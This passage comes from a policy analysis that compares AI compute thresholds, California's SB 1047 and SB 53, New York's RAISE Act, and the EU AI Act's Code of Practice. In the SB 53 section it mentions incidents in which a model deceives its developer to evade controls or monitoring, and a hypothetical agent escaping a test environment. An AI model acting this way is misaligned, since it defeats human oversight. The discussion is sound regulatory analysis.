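All these figures are rough, because most leading developers don't publish their training compute. Where Epoch lacks technical details, it often infers compute from benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is at 6.4 × 10^25 in the 2025 table and above 10^26 in the 2026 list, so outsiders can't say with confidence whether American laws would cover it. OpenAI knows the actual figure, which is what matters under such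 a law, but a regulator still depends heavily on companies to report honestly.

Six of the 33 models have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25. The Commission's 30% margin could decide whether they are covered, since a developer could in good faith report 9 × 10^24 when the true figure was 1.1 × 10^25. None of the six was a leading model by 2025, so the margin creates uncertainty mainly for companies some way behind the frontier, which are also the least able to afford the heavier duties.

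The number of models above the thresholds will grow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (10 in its conservative scenario, 80 in its aggressive one) and more than 200 by 2030. The three identified by May 2026 are well short of that pace, though this may be due more to secrecy than to slower growth. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the EU's threshold by the end of 2028.

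Companies have called on the EU to raise its threshold. Given the counts, their argument is reasonable, because a category meant for the most advanced models becomes hard to justify once it has a hundred members. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would have removed nearly all the models in Epoch's 2025 table that had a numerical estimate, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and both models from Mistral, the only European developer on the list. The change would have eased the obligations on Mistral, but it would also have left out Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download and modify, unless the Commission designated it.

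### The case for compute

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend compute as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look. A developer can estimate compute before training, while it can still change its plans, but cannot test a model's capabilities until at least part of the training is done. The calculation costs almost nothing, and outsiders such as cloud computing companies can check it without learning how the model works. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold leaves small companies alone. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes the same point, noting that the models that use the most compute cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

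Training compute is also a rough indicator of capability. Researchers have found that models trained with more compute predict text better, in fairly regular relationships known as scaling laws, and models that predict text better tend to do better on other tasks. A developer that cut its compute to avoid a law would usually get a weaker model if it used the same methods. Heim and Koessler think this makes the threshold hard to evade.

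*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains that compute is an imperfect guide to capability, and that capability is an imperfect guide to risk, which also depends on who uses the model and how well society can defend itself. Both papers conclude that regulators should use compute to choose which models to examine, and closer tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. The EU and California mostly follow this advice, since passing the threshold obliges a developer to assess its model but does not by itself forbid anything.

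### What compute misses

In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom objected that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He was right that a compute threshold misses such models. But SB 53, which he signed the following year, has the same 10^26 threshold, and its revenue condition spares some developers above it.

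A law that covered every small model that might be dangerous would apply to hundreds of developers, most of whose models are harmless. One compromise is to set a lower compute threshold for models in a particular field. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a general reporting threshold of 10^26 operations but lowered it to 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and neither SB 53 nor RAISE has a similar lower threshold for biological models.

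Better algorithms also gradually reduce the compute a general-purpose model needs to reach a given level of capability, as Heim and Koessler acknowledge, so the models below a fixed threshold become more capable every year. The compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year when they wrote. At that rate, it takes about twenty months to grow tenfold, which is the gap between the EU and American thresholds. A fixed threshold can therefore cover too many models that no longer stand out and miss models that match last year's best with less compute.

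Distillation makes the second problem worse. A developer trains a large parent model, then trains a smaller one to imitate its answers. The small model can gain much of the parent's ability with a fraction of the compute, and the Commission does not count the parent's training towards the small model's total. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train the parent and 5 × 10^24 to train the small model. The EU would presume that the parent poses systemic risk but not the small model, even if they scored similarly on tests of dangerous skills. The Commission's exclusion has a practical reason, which is that a company distilling someone else's model usually cannot know how much compute was used to train it.

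The hardest problem for a training threshold is the compute that developers and customers use after training. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, works through a problem at length before answering and does better on many tasks when it has longer to do so. Such a system's capability depends partly on how much computing power someone uses for each question. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that o1-mini, a much smaller version, could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and Epoch thinks its training compute was probably below even the EU's threshold. A company could also run hundreds of small models together on one task, which a threshold applied to each model separately would miss.

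Reasoning models also need more training after pre-training, the initial run on a large body of text. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count pre-training alone, partly because later fine-tuning usually added only about 1%, and at most about 14%. Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing a year later, cite estimates of 10 to 20% for later training and expect the share to rise. The EU and California both count later training, which now looks like the better choice. A more basic difficulty, according to Caputo (2025), is that regulators could anticipate new capabilities because companies had to gather enormous resources for pre-training, and they will have less warning if progress comes from elsewhere.

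So far, these changes have weakened compute more as a way to rank models than as a way to identify the leading developers. Epoch still assumes that o1 and its successor o3 took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, since OpenAI probably built them on a model at least as good as GPT-4o. OpenAI also made the small versions that fall below the threshold. If a law is mainly meant to identify companies that need watching, missing o1-mini matters less, as long as the resulting duties cover everything the company does.

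### Defining coverage by capability or by company

Legislators could drop the proxy and define coverage by what a model can do, which is closer to what they care about. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop and update a definition based on dangerous capabilities. But a company might not know whether the law applied until it had trained and tested the model, and experts still disagree about how to test for some of the worst dangers, such as a tendency to deceive. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that companies would have a reason not to test for a dangerous ability if finding it brought them under the law.

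They propose regulating companies instead. In their sample wording, a law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration, and a law could instead count only spending on compute. They estimate that five to ten American firms make frontier systems.

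Their main argument is that companies change more slowly than models. A legislature that set a compute threshold in 2023 could not have foreseen o1, but it could have named most of the companies that would matter two years later. A law that covered companies would also not need to define when an altered model becomes a new one. A covered company could report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities it had found, however it divided its work into models. Some dangers also have little to do with any particular model, such as a developer failing to stop a foreign government from stealing a powerful training method, or failing to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems.

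Companies could try to split their spending among subsidiaries to stay under the limit. Banking and employment law already have ways of treating related firms as one, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect evasion to be obvious among so few companies. They take more seriously the objection that their test would miss companies behind the frontier. If many cheaper models became able to help someone make a biological weapon, a law covering only the biggest spenders would not address most of the danger. They concede that they have no very good answer to this, beyond strengthening society's defences.

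The $1 billion threshold would also miss some models that California's law covers. At the prices in the earlier example, a company could pay for seven training runs of 10^26 FLOP in a year for less than $1 billion, though salaries and experiments would take up some of that amount. The spending total could also be disputed, because the sample definition covers research that aims, expressly or foreseeably, at models with reasoning comparable to a typical human's. A large company with many AI projects could argue for months about which ones count.

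SB 53 and RAISE fall somewhere between the two approaches. They use a model's compute to decide whether its developer is covered, and then the developer's revenue to decide how much it has to do. The FRONTIER Act would go further by adding spending on AI as a criterion.

### The most predictable test and the most accurate one

The American combination of 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue is the most predictable test now in law. A company can check both figures itself, and no official can add a smaller model because it seems dangerous. SB 1047 would have been slightly less predictable because it relied on computing prices. A spending test with a narrow accounting definition could be about as predictable as the revenue test, and it would track a company's ability to build frontier models more closely.

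The EU's test is predictable for a developer whose leading model was trained with far more than 10^25 floating-point operations, since that developer will certainly have the heavier duties. It is less predictable for a developer near the threshold, which may hope to rebut the presumption, or for one with an efficient model below it. The guidelines reduce this uncertainty, but they aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

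The same discretion gives the EU the best chance of regulating models according to how dangerous they are. Its legal criterion is capability, and the Commission can designate a model based on evidence about it, whatever its compute. This advantage depends on the Commission having good evidence and using the power. If it never designates a model below the compute threshold, EU law will in practice track danger no better than a compute threshold does. For theft, sabotage and risky internal use, a test based on the company fits better than a capability test or a compute threshold, because those dangers arise from how a developer runs its business.

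Legislators can use different tests for different duties. Registering with a regulator and reporting a model's compute are inexpensive, so a low and slightly inaccurate threshold does little harm there. An expensive duty, such as an annual audit, needs a more accurate test, because a mistake either burdens a harmless company or leaves a dangerous one unexamined.

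## California's move from a duty to prevent harm to a duty to publish

A developer that knows a law applies to it still has to work out how to comply. California's legislature passed two bills about a year apart that set very different duties for much the same group of companies. SB 1047, passed in August 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent disasters. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires them to publish a safety framework and follow it. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both bills.

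### The duties in SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human supervision in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The bill did not set a number for "mass" casualties, and it also covered "other grave harms" of comparable severity. Harm counted only if the model had caused or "materially enabled" it, and harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere was excluded.

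A developer had to meet many of the bill's requirements before training a model. It had to secure the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers, and write a safety and security protocol, the bill's term for a safety framework. The protocol had to describe the developer's tests and safeguards and the conditions under which the developer would shut the model down. It also had to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed them. The developer had to publish a copy, with redactions where necessary, and put senior staff in charge of carrying out the protocol.

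The developer also had to be able to promptly shut down training, the model and any modified versions under its control. Earlier wording appeared to cover copies that other people had downloaded, which no developer could switch off. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) pointed this out in a letter to Wiener on 2 August, and added that hackers might exploit a kill switch.

Before releasing the model, or using it for anything except training and testing, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm. It had to keep records that would let others repeat its tests and take reasonable care to apply safeguards. If an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained, it could not release the model. It also had to report safety incidents to the state Attorney General within 72 hours. From January 2026, it would have had to hire an independent auditor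 every year to check its compliance.

Companies that ran computing clusters fast enough to perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days at top speed had to identify any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model, assess whether the customer meant to train one, and be able to cut the customer off. The fine for a first violation was at most $50,000.

Developers faced much larger fines. For a first violation, the limit was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and for later ones it was 30%. For the $139 million training run in the earlier example, the limits would have been about $14 million and $42 million. These fines applied only if a violation had caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or had created an imminent threat to public safety. A court could also award damages or issue an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it.

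### Phrases that developers could not check themselves against

The bill's central phrase changed twice in the legislature. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an official analysis of the March version, describes a "positive safety determination" that a developer would try to make before training. The developer would have to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. It would have to allow for a reasonable safety margin and for changes others might later make to the model, and certify its answer under penalty of perjury.

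A developer can't test a model that does not exist yet, so this came close to requiring a sworn prediction. The March version excused a good-faith mistake if the developer reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model. But it did not excuse an unreasonable determination, so the developer's protection again depended on whether someone else later considered its determination reasonable. A coalition including the software industry association SIIA (2024) called the bill's standards "vague, broad, impractical, if not impossible".

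A later draft, which the bill-tracking site LegiPlex reproduces with the changes marked, required a developer to "provide reasonable assurance" instead. Under the draft's definition, this did not mean full or practical certainty. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), which build or distribute open-source software and models, complained that the definition was open-ended. They were right, because it did not specify how much assurance short of certainty was enough.

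Wiener amended the bill again in mid-August. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* gives the account of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases, which means the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. They also removed the threat of perjury and a proposed regulator called the Frontier Model Division. Developers no longer had to specify their tests before training, and the state could fine them only after harm or an imminent threat.

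These were large concessions, and "reasonable care" at least had a long history in the courts, though no court had applied it to a frontier model. The final bill listed four considerations: the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. All four were "relevant but not conclusive", so the bill contained no safe harbour, meaning a stated way of complying that protects those who follow it. A developer could write a good protocol, follow it, satisfy its auditor and still lose in court. The comparison with competitors was especially hard to judge in advance, because a developer would see only redacted versions of their protocols and would not know how those protocols might improve.

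The bill also did not make clear how much developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had to do about other people's inexpensive changes. It made developers responsible for "derivatives", but the only fine-tuned copies its definition mentioned were those that had cost more than $10 million to fine-tune. Read literally, this excluded the cheap fine-tuning that people use to remove a model's safeguards. Yet the protocol had to assess the risks of later modifications, which the bill defined to include any fine-tuning.

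Developers could be fined only after harm or an imminent threat, so in an ordinary year the vague wording would probably have led to little more than legal fees and extra caution. But the Attorney General could seek an injunction before any harm had occurred, and even a short delay to a release can be expensive. Calvin replied that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, which is a high bar.

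### The fight over the bill

Wiener argued mainly that developers had already made sensible safety commitments but nobody could enforce them. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind today's models, called the bill a bare minimum with light compliance requirements (*California's AI safety bill will protect consumers*, 2024). In a letter to the state's leaders, Bengio, fellow pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues stressed that developers would not need a licence or a government agency's permission to train a model (*Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, 2024).

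Meta objected that the bill would make companies meet standards that did not exist, telling Wiener that there were no benchmarks for the kind of safety testing it envisaged, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. This was a serious objection in 2024, and the lack of benchmarks also explains why legislators chose such general words. If nobody yet knows which tests work, a legislature can prescribe tests that may be wrong, require reasonable care, or wait. Supporters could add that liability gives developers a reason to help find out which tests work.

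Opponents also disputed whether a developer should answer for what its users do. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face compared a general-purpose model to a word processor, whose maker can't promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) took the opposite view, arguing that a laptop manufacturer can do nothing about a terrorist who uses one of its machines to plan an attack, but a developer can train a model to refuse to help.

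Anthropic's distinction works well for a model that stays on the developer's own servers, but less well for an open-weight model, because fine-tuning can easily remove the refusals. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* argued that under an earlier version of the bill, Meta might have been able to comply only by not releasing its weights. Some supporters thought that would be the right result. If a model really could help someone kill thousands of people, releasing it in a form nobody can recall is hard to call reasonable care. But the rule might also have discouraged the release of models that turned out to be harmless.

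Andreessen Horowitz's letter concentrated on start-ups. The firm claimed that even early-stage AI companies routinely spent more than the bill's cost threshold on training, but its evidence was that many had raised more than $100 million from investors. The threshold applied to the computing cost of a single model, and a company can raise $100 million without spending it all on one training run. The firm was more persuasive about the bill's perjury provision. It predicted that lawyers would tell executives to list every conceivable risk, which would protect the executives but make the documents less informative. Wiener removed the provision two weeks later.

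OpenAI (2024) wrote on 21 August, after those amendments, that engineers might leave California and that only federal rules could provide "clarity and certainty". Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports Wiener's reply that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". That is nearly true. OpenAI objected to state agencies overseeing national security risks, whatever their exact duties, and said it supported the aim of safe development. Its preference for one national law was reasonable, but more than two years later Congress still has not passed one.

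Anthropic changed its position as the bill changed. In July it opposed the existing text and offered to support a version that punished companies after a catastrophe instead of telling them beforehand how to prevent one. The state would require developers to publish a protocol and be honest about it, but would not set its content. A developer whose poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe would share liability for it. Anthropic also wanted 15 days to report incidents instead of 72 hours, arguing that a shorter deadline would distract the people dealing with the problem.

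Wiener adopted many of these proposals and rejected others, including the longer deadline. In a second letter, on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It thought companies like itself could manage the compliance burden. But auditors would have to measure compliance with the whole bill, including the duty of reasonable care, and Anthropic still worried because it could not tell how they and the state agency that regulated them would interpret it.

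### The veto and the report that followed

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by about three to one, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill ignored small models and took no account of whether a system worked with sensitive data, made critical decisions or operated in a high-risk setting. He wrote that the bill would apply stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

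Ordinary product law takes that approach, but it does little about the theft or misuse of a general-purpose model. Newsom accepted that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and that it might have to act without Congress, provided that it relied on evidence. He did not object that developers would be unable to tell whether they had complied. Senator Scott Wiener said in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement published by his office, that the veto message faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far.

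Newsom then asked a group of academics and industry experts what the state should do, and they published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025. According to CSIS, the report treated transparency as the key to better research on frontier safety and proposed that independent experts evaluate models for dangers and vulnerabilities. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it described the group's approach as "trust but verify".

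One argument for transparency is that a legislature that doesn't know what good safety practice looks like can require companies to disclose what they do, then legislate further once it has learned more. The findings at the start of SB 53 follow this reasoning. They describe incident reports as a way to monitor models after release, and whistleblower protection as a way to reveal what companies would otherwise keep secret. Legislators added a duty to hire an outside evaluator in July 2025, according to CSIS, but removed it before the final vote, so the law relies more on companies' own disclosures than on outside checks.

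### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) and Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). One comparison says the law starts in 2027, possibly because 1 January 2027 appears several times in the statute as the deadline for the state's own first reports, such as a summary of the incidents developers have reported.

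SB 53 (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects. These include how it identifies model capabilities that could be catastrophic, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The developer must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

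When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments, their results and any involvement of outside evaluators. It can include this in the system card, the technical document that leading developers already publish with their models. The report can come out on the day of release, so the law imposes no waiting period. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

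Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office, as Anthropic had wanted in 2024. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But SB 53 defines incidents much more narrowly than SB 1047 did. Under SB 1047, a developer would have had to report the theft of a model's weights if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, a theft or a loss of control is reportable only once it has led to death or injury, unless it fits another category. One category that requires no injury covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. If an AI agent broke out of a test environment and hurt nobody, its developer might therefore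 have to report the escape, depending on how the agent got out.

SB 53 bars developers from silencing or punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The new protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents, whereas SB 1047 would have covered all employees and many contractors. California's general whistleblower law still protects others who report violations.

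The Attorney General can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. Even if nobody is harmed, a large developer can be fined for failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or breaking its own framework. Smaller frontier developers also have to publish basic reports and disclose incidents, but the section on fines applies only to large ones.

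### New York follows

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York ended up with a similar law. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was closer to SB 1047. It barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to drop the ban and cut the maximum first fine to $1 million. CSIS reports that an early version also required outside evaluation, which met fierce opposition. The signed text only requires developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators.

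New York's RAISE Act kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Once it takes effect on 1 January 2027, a developer that has to report the same incident in both states will in practice need to be ready within three days, so California's longer deadline will be of little help.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE, as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Much the same as SB 53 |
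| Ban on releasing a dangerous model | Yes, if the risk is unreasonable | No | No |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Outside checks | Annual audit | Disclose whether outsiders took part | Disclose whether outsiders took part |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | All employees and many contractors | Employees who handle catastrophic risk | None |
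| Duties on computing providers | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum fine for a first violation | 10% of training compute cost, only after harm or an imminent threat | $1 million | $1 million |

### A standard that the company writes

SB 53 is much easier to obey than SB 1047 would have been. A developer can check whether it has published a document or met a deadline, and the promises it has to keep are ones it wrote itself. The extra cost is probably small for the leading companies, which were already doing most of what the law requires. But the law sets no minimum level of safety. The legislature found that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", yet the statute does not make this a duty.

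Suppose two developers each discover that a new model gives a novice real help in making a biological weapon, and each releases it anyway. One had promised in its framework to withhold any such model, while the other had promised only to consider test results before a release. The state can fine the first for breaking its framework, but the second may have complied fully with its own. Developers' lawyers therefore have a reason to recommend weaker promises. Anthropic warned in August 2024 that transparency alone could let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face only public disapproval. Its proposal that July had included liability after a catastrophe as the remedy. SB 53 resembles that proposal but omits the liability.

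Anthropic nevertheless endorsed SB 53, praising it for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year's effort. That description fits the early drafts of SB 1047 better than the final bill. Anthropic itself had called the final bill's protocols flexible, with details "up to" developers. The bill still required developers to build a shutdown capability and hire auditors, but its main requirement was that they prevent harm.

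SB 53 turns a published promise into a legal obligation, which is the best reply to the criticism. Before it, a Californian developer could adopt a strict policy, win praise for it and then ignore it when a competitor caught up. A developer that does this can now be fined, and an employee who handles safety risks is legally protected when reporting it. Publication also lets customers, journalists and rival companies see when a framework is vague. How much this matters depends on whether anyone with influence over the developer cares. A bank choosing a supplier might, but few people choose a chatbot based on its developer's safety policy.

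Under SB 53, a developer can also relax a promised limit that its new model would fail, release the model, and publish its reasons up to 30 days after the change. It would have to summarise its risk assessment at release, so the change would be hard to hide for long. This flexibility has a legitimate use, because a limit set before anyone has tested a new kind of model may turn out to be badly drawn. A company can also be unsure whether it has complied even with its own rules. Anthropic's leaders, including its chief executive, spent months refining the company's first safety policy, but applying it to a product launch still "uncovered many ambiguities".

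Legislators could have made vague promises less of a problem without restoring the duty of reasonable care. SB 1047 required protocols to be objective and detailed enough for a third party to check, but SB 53 has no such requirement. Including one in SB 53 would have made weak promises easier to recognise and compliance more predictable for developers. Developers would have lost some flexibility, but could still have chosen their own limits.

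The fines are too small to deter many violations by themselves. A company at the law's revenue threshold of $500 million takes in about $1.4 million a day, more than the maximum fine for one violation. Fines for several violations could add up, though the statute has no rule for counting them. A company that would gain months of sales by violating its framework could treat the fine as a cost of doing business, unless it feared the publicity or a lawsuit more.

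Victims of an attack could sue the developer because SB 53 leaves California's ordinary negligence law in place. Andreessen Horowitz argued that contracts with users limit a software developer's liability, but its argument concerned purely economic losses. Victims of an attack would usually have physical injuries and no contract with the developer. They would still have to prove that the developer's carelessness contributed to a terrorist's or criminal's actions. SB 1047 would have made the developer's responsibility for such actions clearer and required courts to consider the developer's protocol. Without those provisions, a developer can comply fully with SB 53 and still not know what a court would expect of it after a disaster.

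## How the EU turns broad duties into specific ones, and enforces them

California gave up on a general duty to prevent harm and instead holds developers to promises they write themselves. The EU kept a general duty in its AI Act, which requires a company with one of the most capable models to reduce the dangers the model poses, even if the company's own safety framework promises very little. The Act states this duty broadly, and most of the detail comes from a voluntary code of practice and the Commission's guidelines.

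### The duties in the Act

Article 53 applies to providers of all general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, which reproduces the law as it stood in July 2026, a provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and how the model performed, which regulators can ask for at any time. It must also give separate information to companies that build the model into their own products, so that they understand what the model can and can't do. The provider needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to find and respect notices from rights holders who don't want their work used for data mining. Finally, it must publish a summary of the content it used for training.

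A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence and makes the weights public doesn't have to prepare either kind of documentation. This exception doesn't apply if the model poses systemic risk.

Article 55 adds heavier duties for models with systemic risk. Providers must evaluate these models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks from developing, selling or using the models. They must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The remaining duty is to protect the models' cybersecurity (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The Act requires an "adequate" level of protection, the same word used in the invented example of a vague standard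 for model weights.

Even the definition of systemic risk requires judgement. The definition quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* includes "reasonably foreseeable" negative effects on safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if they can spread at scale. The Act also doesn't give providers a number for how much testing is enough.

Legislators had good reasons to be vague. When they finished the Act in 2024, there were few agreed protocols for testing whether a model was dangerous, which was also Meta's complaint about SB 1047 that year. Any tests written into the Act would have been partly guesswork, and replacing them would have required the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. Kaplow's cost argument also supports vague duties here, since only a few companies would apply the rules. The Act therefore leaves the details to quicker procedures.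 The Commission can change the lists of required documentation by itself, and Article 56 provides for codes of practice.

### What the Code and the guidelines add

Thirteen independent experts drew up the Code of Practice, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, after the Act's deadline of 2 May. The guidelines followed on 18 July, so providers had about two weeks to study both documents together before the duties began on 2 August. But the Act gave them a year before the Commission could enforce those duties.

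The Code's transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while its third chapter, Safety and Security, applies only to the few with systemic-risk models. The transparency chapter turns the documentation duty into a form. According to Skadden (2025), another law firm, the form's fields include the model's architecture, size, licence, intended uses, training data, computing power and energy use, and most answers have a recommended limit of 200 or 300 words. A provider can fill in the form without asking a lawyer what "documentation" means. Compliance is cheap, though a regulator won't learn very much from 300 words on a training process.

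The Safety and Security chapter also turns the duty to report incidents "without undue delay" into specific deadlines. Signatories have two days to make a first report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (such as the theft of a model's weights), ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Each deadline runs from when the signatory learns that its model was involved. These deadlines are specific enough for a developer to put in a staff manual. The rule on stolen weights goes further than SB 53, under which a theft generally becomes reportable only after somebody has died or been injured.

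The chapter is also more specific about which dangers to look for. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commission's examples of systemic risk include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Signatories must examine all four risks for each model the chapter covers. They must also write a safety framework, secure their models against theft, send the AI Office a report on each model and, in some circumstances, let outsiders evaluate the model.

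Developers still largely decide how much risk is too much. A signatory to the Code sets its own criteria, explains them, expresses them as measurable levels of capability, and commits not to go ahead with a model that fails them. In the earlier biological weapon example, the developer promised only to consider its test results. That promise may have complied with California's law, but it would be too vague under the Code. If the developer had instead written measurable but very lax criteria, the Commission could still conclude that it had failed to mitigate a systemic risk under Article 55. This protects the public better, but it also means a developer can't be certain that its criteria are good enough.

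The guidelines deal mostly with the Act's scope, but they also explain when the European Commission thinks the duties start and stop. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, though it will assess each case separately. A company that reads them can therefore predict fairly well what the Commission will argue, but it can be less sure that a court will agree.

### What a provider gains by signing

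According to the European Commission, a provider that signs the Code may rely on it to demonstrate compliance with Articles 53 and 55, and the Commission will focus on checking whether the provider follows the Code. A signatory that opts out of a chapter loses this benefit for that chapter. The Commission also promised that if a signatory had not carried out every measure immediately after signing, the AI Office would assume good faith and help it catch up. Signatories can withdraw at any time.

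Carefully following the Code can also help protect a provider from fines, because the Commission can fine only intentional or negligent breaches, and such a provider would be hard to call negligent. If the Commission does set a fine, Article 101 requires it to take account of commitments the provider made in a code.

The Code does not provide a full safe harbour. A provider gets stronger protection from a harmonised standard, a technical specification that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Under *Article 55*, a provider that meets such a standard gets a "presumption of conformity" for the duties the standard covers, so the Commission would have to assume that the provider complied unless evidence showed otherwise. The Code carries no such presumption, so a signatory uses it as evidence that it complied. No harmonised standard exists yet for these duties. When one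 does, providers will no longer have the same legal right to rely on the Code.

A company that doesn't sign the Code has to show "alternative adequate means" of compliance. It must tell the AI Office what measures it has taken and explain why they are sufficient. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the Code. It also warns that companies that don't sign may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about what they are doing.

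| Route | What the provider has to show | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard (none yet) | That it meets the standard | A legal presumption that it complies, as far as the standard goes |
| Code of Practice | That it carries out the chapters it signed | An accepted way to demonstrate compliance, and narrower supervision |
| Its own measures | What it does and why that is enough, for instance by comparison with the Code | A case-by-case assessment, and probably more questions |

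The gap analysis gives the Code influence over companies that reject it. A non-signatory may protect its models differently, but it will probably have to explain each difference to officials who regard the Code as adequate. That freedom is still useful to a company with unusual models or a better method, but most others would likely spend less by following the Code than by defending an alternative.

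### Who signed and who refused

Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* names Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha among the first signatories. The current list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* is somewhat shorter but still includes all seven. It has 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Anthropic, plus xAI, which signed one chapter. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on it.

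Meta refused to sign the Code, claiming that it would restrict innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, also complained that the Code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the Act. The Code contains many specific commitments that appear nowhere in the Act, and a signatory invites the Commission to check all of them. Refusing to sign is the less certain route, but it lets Meta argue that the Act requires less. Meta has to make that argument to the Commission, probably more than once.

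xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* quotes its statement that it "supports AI safety". The company thought that other parts of the Act and the Code would damage innovation, and that the copyright provisions overreached. It therefore has to demonstrate its compliance on transparency and copyright in some other way. xAI's choice is informative, because the chapter it accepted is the only one written specifically for the most advanced models. Its quarrel was mainly with rules that also cover ordinary ones.

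### Powers, staff and fines

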